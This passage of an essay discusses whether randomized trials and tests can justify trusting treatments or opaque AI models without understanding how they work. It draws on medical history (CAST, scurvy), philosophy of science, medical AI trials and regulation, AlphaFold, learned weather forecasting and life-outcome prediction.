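A randomized trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows how. Let Y₁ be 1 if a patient would survive the next year with the drug and 0 if not, and define Y₀ the same way for a year without it. The drug's average effect on survival is the mean of Y₁ minus the mean of Y₀. Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same patient. Comparing people who happened to take the drug with people who didn't can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

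Random assignment deals with this. Suppose a coin toss sets T, which is 1 for patients who get the drug and 0 for the rest. A coin toss cannot depend on how ill, careful or rich a patient is, so on average the two groups are alike before treatment, including in ways nobody has thought to measure. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0] = \mathbb{E}[Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0].$$

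Researchers can estimate the left side from the survival rates in the two groups, and a larger trial reduces the role of chance. The equation holds whatever the drug does inside the body. Researchers usually give the second group a placebo and don't tell patients or doctors who is getting which, so that this knowledge can't change how they behave.

*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) describes a case where research without randomization was misleading. In the 1980s, researchers compared the records of 2,656 women who took hormone replacement therapy with those of 3,437 who did not, and the treatment seemed to reduce deaths from nearly every cause except cancer. Biologists could explain the apparent benefit to the heart, since oestrogen lowers fats in the blood and widens blood vessels. But in 2002 a large randomized trial found more heart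 disease and strokes among women on the therapy. In the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones are unlikely to prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in how they lived.

A trial's result is an average over the people who took part. It does not show which of them benefited, or whether older or sicker patients would respond the same way.

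### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, many doctors thought they knew how to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. Survivors whose hearts often produced extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, known as CAST, tested this on survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. All of them first tried the drugs. By March 1989, one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, as the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, and only those 1,727 went on to random assignment between the drug that had worked for them and a placebo. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide parts early because too many patients on those drugs were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac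 Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The difference in the death rate was

$$\frac{63}{755} - \frac{26}{743} \approx 8.3\% - 3.5\% = 4.8\%,$$

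or about one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. This is roughly four times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The third drug, moricizine, went into a second trial, which researchers also stopped early. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

Doctors could hardly have discovered this from their own patients. Everyone in the main trial had responded to a drug as expected from the theory. Patients on the drugs also had no more fainting, angina or heart failure than those on placebo, so a doctor would have seen better heart traces and few warning signs. According to the trial's final report in 1991, the mechanism behind the extra deaths remained unknown. Researchers have since suggested that the drugs slow electrical signals, which can be dangerous in heart muscle short of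 blood. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some people whose hearts are otherwise healthy.

The count of extra beats was used like a benchmark score. It was easy to measure and related to the outcome doctors cared about, but the drugs improved the count while making that outcome worse.

### Lemons and limes

The history of scurvy has the opposite lesson. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with the disease into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who got oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice routinely in the 1790s, and scurvy largely disappeared from its ships.

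Nobody knew that the juice worked because it contained vitamin C, and many people credited the acid. In the second half of the nineteenth century, the navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which are just as sour. Sailors had long called both juices "lime juice", so the switch hardly seemed like a change of medicine. In 1918, *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* reported animal tests in which fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as lemon juice and preserved lime juice was useless.

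The navy took a long time to notice, partly because scurvy can take four to eight months to appear and steamships had made most voyages shorter. Polar expeditions revealed the problem. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed for the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed remarkably free of scurvy through two hard years. The crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which sailed in 1875 with lime juice, suffered badly by the end of their first winter.

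This failure led doctors to doubt that citrus juice had ever worked. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical periodical, asked whether the sailor's daily dose was a mere fetish. It described experiments by Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley, who gave monkeys tinned meat that had stood open for days. The monkeys developed what looked like scurvy, while others that ate freshly opened meat did not, and Jackson and Harley concluded that tainted food caused the disease. They also had the example of the explorers Nansen and Johansen, who had lived on fresh bear and walrus meat without vegetables or lime juice and stayed free of scurvy. Fresh meat contains a little vitamin C, but nobody knew that in 1900. Two years later, Robert Falcon Scott's men got scurvy in the Antarctic.

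A simple comparison of lemon juice with lime juice would have exposed the mistake without any knowledge of vitamins, but people who thought acid was the active ingredient had no reason to make it. Developers of the pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals were in a similar position, since they had not thought to test the difference that mattered.

### Whether causal claims need a mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists need evidence both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism links them. A correlation alone could have many explanations. Regions with more storks may have more births, but storks have no means of producing babies, so something else must explain the pattern. Russo and Williamson also cited historical cases. Doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that antiseptic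 procedures prevented childbed fever, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it, and they did not fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer until they knew of a mechanism.

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that has shaped clinical guidelines since the 1990s, gives mechanisms a much smaller role. Its supporters rank randomized trials well above reasoning from biology. *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence‐based medicine era* explains that, at the extreme, this view makes it irrelevant how or why a treatment works.

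Howick takes a middle position. He thinks high-quality trials can establish causation without a mechanism, and he argues that Russo and Williamson's own example of Semmelweis counts against them, because mothers and babies died while doctors waited for an explanation of his results. But he also thinks reasoning from mechanisms can be good evidence if it forms a complete chain from the treatment to something patients care about, such as living longer. Each uncertain step makes the chain less likely to hold. If an argument has five steps, each 90% likely to hold independently of the others, the whole chain has only a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of holding. Doctors knew that the CAST drugs reduced extra heartbeats, but they were guessing that this would reduce deaths.

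Howick tests his view on a 2001 trial of prayer. Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 hospital patients into two groups, and someone prayed for the patients in one of them. The patients had been in hospital between four and ten years earlier, yet the group that received prayers had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Most people would reject this result because it requires causes to come after their effects, and that rejection seems to support Russo and Williamson.

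Howick replies that the trial's statistics give enough reason to doubt it. Deaths did not fall, the other differences were tiny, and it is unclear whether Leibovici had chosen those outcomes in advance. If a researcher tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. His criticism is fair, but I suspect few readers would have looked so hard for faults in a trial of aspirin. People's knowledge of how the world works affects how much evidence they demand, even when they can evaluate the trial without knowing a mechanism.

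Williamson has answered Howick by clarifying that the thesis requires scientists to have evidence that some mechanism exists, but not to be able to describe it. A randomized trial can supply that evidence. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) defends this version of the thesis. A good trial makes other explanations of a correlation unlikely, which is indirect evidence that the treatment is doing something. Howick finds this circular, because the trial would prove the effect first and the mechanism only by implication.

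On the clarified version, psychiatrists can accept lithium, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. They still disagree about how much laboratory evidence should count when trials are weak. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, which removes a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its trials had given conflicting results on whether it helped patients, and its maker later abandoned it. Critics of Russo and Williamson treat the case as a warning about trusting mechanisms. But two later drugs that remove amyloid did slow the disease modestly, so the theory behind aducanumab had some merit.

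Greenhalgh (2026) argues in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* that the two kinds of evidence cannot be fully separated, because researchers use mechanisms to design trials. In a trial of folic acid, women began taking it before they conceived. The researchers chose this timing because the tube that becomes the spinal cord closes by about the 28th day of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. If the women had started at their first antenatal visit, the trial would have found no benefit however many took part. Researchers can therefore test a treatment without knowing how it works, but they may need to know something about the disease to ask the right question.

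### London's argument for judging models like drugs

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to defend opaque models in medicine. He first observes that people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in some fields can. A structural engineer, for example, knows enough about materials and loads to calculate whether a bridge will stand. This seems right, though engineers gained that kind of knowledge only after many failures, such as boiler explosions.

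London's next premise is that medicine is not like structural engineering. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and about half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although their developers had theories about why they should work. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. CAST also supports this premise, which is probably the strongest part of the argument.

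He infers that in such a field careful testing is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. This holds when doctors have to choose between the two, but an explanation can still add something to a good test. The navy's switch to limes is an example of what can go wrong without an explanation.

London also doubts that reading a medical model would provide the missing causal knowledge, because networks learn associations. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance that a patient would return to hospital, but a doctor who knows this still doesn't know why the link exists or what to do about it. A readable model might even lead doctors to treat an association as a cause. He thinks the asthma rule carried this risk, since its prediction was sound but using it to decide who needed care would have been a mistake. He recommends testing a model for the exact decision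 it will inform, though testing the asthma rule that way would have endangered patients.

The last premise concerns the harm that demanding explanations can do. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss five more of every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Rudin would reply that hospitals face this choice less often than London supposes. Other defenders of interpretability add that a model's accuracy on its own matters less than what doctors do with its answers, and that doctors may use a model better if they understand it.

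London therefore concludes that regulators should approve a model for specific uses, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers should test it on varied data, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

The comparison with drugs is weakest in one respect: a model's inputs change more than a drug or the human body does. A lithium ion is identical in every pharmacy, and human kidneys change very slowly, but a model's inputs depend on scanners, record-keeping and local habits, which hospitals change all the time. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Drugs also work differently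 in different patients, but doctors usually have some idea which differences matter, such as age or kidney disease. London can answer that hospitals should therefore test models more often. They would then need to test models far more often than anybody tests a drug, and they would still have to guess which changes call for a new test.

Most medical models have also never been through the kind of trial that justifies using lithium. A 2024 review by Han and colleagues found 86 randomized trials of AI in clinical practice, whereas the FDA had authorised almost 700 devices that use AI by late 2023. London wants such trials, so this does not refute him, but hospitals cannot use his argument to defend most of the models they now have.

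A third objection is that doctors owe patients reasons. A psychiatrist can tell a patient why she recommends lithium by describing the diagnosis, the trial results and the side effects, without explaining how the drug works. A radiologist who relies on a network can give similar reasons for trusting it in general, including its error rate. But if the patient asks what on her own scan suggested cancer, the radiologist may have no answer, which leaves her little to discuss with another doctor if she wants a second opinion. This matters most when a model decides without a doctor. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

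### The Swedish mammography trial

One medical model has now been tested in roughly the kind of trial London asked for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women who had breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

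The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among the 52,872 in the control group, a 12% lower rate. Random variation would often produce a difference of about 13 cancers between groups of this size, so a difference of 11 is not statistically significant. But the researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is within that limit.

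Radiologists in the AI group also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% in the control group. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work.

The increase in detection needs some care. These percentages come from 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers but left only 11 fewer to appear later. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen at all, the detection rate would still have risen to

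$$\frac{338}{338 + 93} \approx 78.4\%.$$

Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding extra cancers that would probably not have appeared within two years. Some of these might have become dangerous later, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have harmed the women, who would then have had unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds should help distinguish the two.

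The trial is good evidence that Swedish radiologists can use this system safely without an explanation of how it works. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test the system working alone. It was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants hospitals that adopt such systems to monitor them continuously.

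### What regulators require of medical AI

American law does not generally require the maker of a medical AI device to explain its outputs. The FDA clears most such devices after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, often by measuring their accuracy on stored images. In 2016, however, Congress exempted from medical device regulation some software that advises doctors, provided, among other conditions, that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

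Because developers can retrain a model, a 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, including how the maker will test each new version. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. That rule was designed for faults people notice, but a doctor may never learn that a program missed a tumour. In January 2025, the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance recommending that makers describe a model's data and limitations to users and plan how to monitor its performance after sale.

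The European Union formally requires more. Its medical device law already requires makers to collect evidence about safety and performance for as long as a device is in use. Under the AI Act of 2024, high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must also be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must allow human oversight, and their makers must monitor them after sale. A maker might meet the transparency requirement by providing clear instructions and error rates, without explaining how the network reaches its answers. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. This right covers systems for emergency triage but not programs that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

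The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start applying to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to a year.

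## Natural science: whether an opaque model can explain anything

A hospital can adopt a model because patients do better with it, whether or not anybody knows why. Scientists usually want an explanation as well. If biologists stopped asking how proteins fold because a program already gave them the shapes, their field would arguably have lost part of its purpose. Some philosophers think that scientists who use opaque models give up understanding for better predictions. Others think an opaque model can help people understand the world even if nobody understands how the model works.

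### Sullivan's link uncertainty

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* makes the best-known argument on the optimistic side. It begins outside machine learning, with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. Repeating this rule produces a segregated board, even though a coin stays put when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Nobody needs to know which coin moved when, or whether a person or a computer moved it, to understand this result. But the model shows only how segregation could arise from mild preferences. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence that people there move for this reason, and Schelling had none at the time.

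Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is what mainly limits understanding. To test the idea, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

One network identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong, and the network can help doctors understand why they should remove a particular mole. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. Its link is weaker because the network apparently tracked doctors' decisions as well as disease. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its designers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so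 having had the test is weak evidence of illness.

The third network guessed from photographs on dating websites whether people were gay or straight. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was gay 91% of the time. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the network about the causes of sexual orientation, however accurate it is.

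Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that something besides opacity matters, because the three networks differ so much in what people can learn from them. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, since people might learn more from all three if they could read them. Critics could also say that dermatologists supplied most of the understanding in the melanoma case. Sullivan accepts that people need a rough idea of what a network uses; without one, nobody would have known about the grooming.

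### Beisbart's conditions for an explanation

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets a stricter standard. Suppose a meteorologist runs a network that predicts a thunderstorm. Drawing on several theories of understanding, Beisbart says that to understand why the storm will occur, the meteorologist needs an explanation, meaning an argument that concludes that it will occur and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation must be at least roughly correct. The meteorologist must accept it, have good reason to do so, and be able to reason with it, for example by saying what would happen if the air were drier.

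Beisbart then writes out the network's calculation as an argument, which in simplified form runs:

1. The atmosphere is now in state x.
2. Its state tomorrow depends on its state today in the way the function f describes.
3. The atmosphere will therefore be in state f(x) tomorrow.

A long record of good forecasts gives the meteorologist reason to believe the second premise, but she can't tell whether f is made up of laws of airflow or of many correlations. A traditional weather simulation has the same form, but its programmers wrote the laws into f themselves. She might still trust that the network contains the right explanation without having that explanation herself, much as Beisbart might trust that Berta knows where the party is without knowing how to get there.

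Researchers have sometimes found a law inside a neural network. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws.

He also objects that link uncertainty can be low when there is no explanation. Sailors, for example, have excellent evidence connecting barometer readings with storms, but the readings don't explain the storms. Sullivan could answer that she requires evidence about the causes or dependencies a model has uncovered, not just about its predictions. That would rule out the barometer. But scientists would then have to find out what a network has uncovered, and its opacity makes this difficult.

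Beisbart's negative verdict applies to a single prediction from a network that nobody has investigated further. Scientists can learn more by running a model repeatedly with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger describe a machine learning model that reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when its inputs included human influences on the climate. This suggests that those influences caused the rise, and nobody had to look inside the model to find that out. The method can mislead if the input that researchers change is a proxy for another cause missing from the data, so they already need to know a good deal about the climate to trust the result.

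### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) thinks philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because of experiments, so it didn't matter that a daydream is poor evidence.

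Duede's first case comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number that comes from its algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then identified the three measurements that most affected its predictions and used them to form a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they revised the conjecture and proved it. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so people can accept the theorem without understanding the network.

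Duede's second case is less secure. In 2018 a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. The researchers found that three quantities related to stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, and Duede presents this as a new insight into earthquakes. But in 2019 Mignan and Broccardo reached the same AUC with a statistical model that had two fitted parameters, whereas the network had more than 13,000. Duede's distinction still holds, because Mignan and Broccardo could check the result without examining the network's internal workings. But the episode suggests that a high score can mislead people about how much they have discovered, especially when they have compared it only with a weak alternative.

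The distinction also does not help when the network's output is itself the finding. Duede accepts that opacity is a real problem in such cases and gives protein structure prediction as an example.

Ratti argues that the harm done by a model's opacity depends on what scientists are trying to do. Cancer biologists who want to explain a tumour need to know which molecules act on which, and in what order. They can't learn this from a network with thousands of interacting features, because they can't match its parts to the parts of a cell. Opacity does little damage when biologists want to sort tumours into types, because they can check the network's sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements. But Ratti warns that, since the tools are good at sorting and poor at explaining, biologists who adopt them may gradually come to treat sorting as the goal of their field.

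### AlphaFold and protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested whether computers can predict shapes. Every two years, the organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so the answers can't have been in anyone's training data.

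CASP's main score is the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) If the shares are 80%, 92%, 98% and 100%, the score is

$$\frac{80 + 92 + 98 + 100}{4} = 92.5.$$

Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, far ahead of every other entrant. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first Nobel for research driven by a benchmark.

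AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting the final shape of most proteins that have one stable shape, but it left open how a protein reaches that shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A protein trying ten trillion of them a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. They must follow some route that avoids most of the possible shapes. AlphaFold's predictions don't include that route or explain why some proteins misfold and cause disease.

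AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. It compares a protein with related proteins in other species to find positions that tend to change together, which suggests that they touch in the folded shape. Researchers dispute whether it has also learned some of the physics. In 2022 Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate shapes without the related sequences, and it was good at identifying the nearly correct ones. They suggested that it had learned an approximate energy function, a rule for how stable a shape is, and needed the related sequences mainly to direct its search.

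Later tests were less encouraging. In 2024 Chakravarty and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two shapes. In hundreds of thousands of attempts, the models found both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven outside it. In 2025 Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models, which also predict how proteins bind to other molecules. They took an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket and, on the computer, first removed the chemical groups that grip ATP and then filled the space with bulky ones. ATP should no longer have bound there, but the models mostly kept putting it in or near the same place.

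These altered proteins are unlike anything in nature, so the failures don't make AlphaFold less reliable for ordinary proteins. But they are evidence about what it has learned, because Woodward tests understanding with what-if questions of this kind. The models seem to have learned some regularities about stable shapes, but not how the forces between atoms work in general.

Beisbart's conditions concern why a protein has its shape, but biologists have gained a great deal of understanding from AlphaFold, mostly about other questions. A researcher who wants to know how a drug blocks an enzyme may not be asking why the enzyme has its shape. She can start from the predicted shape, check it by experiment and reason from there with ordinary chemistry.

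### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, scientists already have the kind of explanation that biologists lack for protein folding. They have known the main equations of airflow since the nineteenth century, and traditional forecasts solve them step by step on a grid covering the planet. A learned forecaster trains on decades of past weather and predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the present one without solving these equations.

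Machine-learning weather forecasts improved quickly. Beisbart describes a 2021 system of 32 networks that was slightly worse than the leading physical model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. By 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind's networks were beating the centre's forecasts on most measures. In February 2025 the centre began running its own learned model alongside the physical one, and reported that it was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. According to preliminary figures for that year's Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physical model.

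Learned weather forecasting still depends on physics. The networks train on records of past weather made by combining observations with a physical model, which fills in the places where nobody took measurements. Meteorologists can also use the usual theory to explain a storm that a network forecasts. They lack an explanation of how the network produced the forecast, which matters mainly when they need to decide whether to believe an unusual one.

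Researchers have experimented on opaque models to test whether they behave like the systems they predict. In 2024 Hakim and Masanam gave the weather model Pangu-Weather artificial disturbances, such as steady heating in part of the tropics, and it responded much as theory says the atmosphere should. But an earlier study by Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly.

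Extreme weather is the harder test. In 2025 Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one version of a learned forecaster on all the available weather data and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. Both were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second couldn't forecast category 5 storms, so it had not learned from weak storms how strong ones develop. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This helps explain why a learned model can do so well in a real hurricane season and still be unreliable for a storm stronger than any on record.

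In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that the European centre's physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than learned models did. The learned models tended to underestimate record heat, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. The physical model's equations apply even at temperatures nobody has measured, so forecasters have a good reason to keep running both kinds of model.

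### The Fragile Families Challenge

Scientists can also learn from bad predictions. In 2017 sociologists invited researchers to predict six life outcomes for American 15-year-olds, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. Entrants had up to 12,942 pieces of information about each family from the children's first nine years.

The organisers scored each entry by

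$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where y_i is the true outcome, ŷ_i the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores about 0. Of 160 submissions, the best scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was √0.81, or 90%, of the error from guessing the average for everybody. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, reported that the best entries barely beat a simple benchmark model. That model used only four variables. The errors also depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on the technique it used.

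According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, concluding that lives are unpredictable requires assuming that the models are good enough and the data complete enough. Neither assumption is certain here. A few thousand families is a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact. The families were also poorer than average, and 15 is a volatile age. Another study, of people in their forties, reached a score of 0.53 for predicting hourly wages.

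Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divided the error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

The first part is the variation among people with identical recorded information X, which no method can remove without new information. The second part comes from failing to learn the right average for each such group. Suppose half the children with a certain set of survey answers have a grade average of 2.5 and half have 3.5. The best prediction for all of them is 3.0, which has a squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 3.2 has an average squared error of 0.29, and better learning could remove only the extra 0.04.

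Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the first part comes from. One girl's father died after the last survey that entrants could use, and her grades collapsed. A boy with an expected average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he took his online classes in the basement and played video games there. A girl called Lola did better than predicted. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, which the survey had missed. More data might have captured the neighbour's help, but no survey at age nine could record a death that happened later.

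Later work suggests that the poor results extend beyond the six outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tried up to 15,160 models on each of 484 outcomes from the same survey. Most were hard to predict. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that dealt with the objection about sample size. Researchers predicted who would have a child within three years, some using government records covering about six million people and others using a detailed survey of under 1,400. The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births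 that the model predicted, and is 1 for perfect predictions. The best model scored 0.59 with the government records and 0.76 with the survey. Using only people's own statements about whether and when they wanted children scored 0.64. With the government records, training on more than about 100,000 people brought little further improvement.

Sivak and colleagues could also estimate the best score anyone could have achieved on the survey, because biologists know roughly how much chance affects conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. The team simulated these and found a ceiling of between 0.86 and 0.94. Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall, and the rest could come from missing information, poor methods or other kinds of chance. The team could not have isolated the role of chance in reproduction from the scores alone, without an explanation of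 how births happen. Sociologists have no comparable explanation of how teenagers come to get their grades, so the Fragile Families results support only the narrower conclusion that people working with this kind of data should expect poor predictions.

Richer data may make some outcomes easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958, and its predictions were nearly as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessment. But the study also states that prediction alone isn't enough to understand what connects the essays with the outcomes.

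### Illusions of understanding

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon in depth because they have a tool that predicts it. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test, and that an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data and the people behind it. Messeri and Crockett feared that a whole field could favour the same tools and questions, leaving few people able to notice what it was missing.

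One reply is that scientists had illusions of understanding long before they had AI, and that prediction is a good way to expose them. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets, and people lowered their ratings after trying to write out an explanation. The sociologist Duncan Watts has argued that his field has a similar problem, because a story about why someone's life went wrong can seem convincing afterwards even if nobody could have used it to predict anything. He wants sociologists to test their explanations on new cases. The Fragile Families Challenge did something close to this, and the score of 0.19 cast doubt on researchers' belief that they knew what shapes children's lives.

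This is a strong reply to the first illusion, provided that people compare a model with simple alternatives and test it in unfamiliar conditions, as Mignan and Broccardo did for earthquakes and Sun and colleagues did for hurricanes. It is weaker against the second, because contests favour questions with plenty of data and a clear right answer. Ratti thinks the tools could shift a field's goals in the same direction. CASP's main score, for example, measures the final shape of a protein, so a team that worked out how proteins fold would not outrank AlphaFold unless it also predicted their shapes more accurately.

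## Mathematics: proofs that are correct but not understood

In the natural sciences, a model that has passed every test can still fail on the next case, which is one reason scientists want to know how it works. A mathematical proof covers every case. For most of history, people could trust a proof only by following it, so anyone who was sure of a theorem usually had some idea why it was true. Now a computer can check a formal proof, in which every step is written out, and mathematicians can then be about as sure of the theorem as they are of anything, even if nobody understands the argument.

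School mathematics already has small examples of this. The first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove it by induction, assume that the first n − 1 odd numbers add up to (n − 1)² and add the next one, 2n − 1:

$$(n-1)^2 + (2n-1) = n^2.$$

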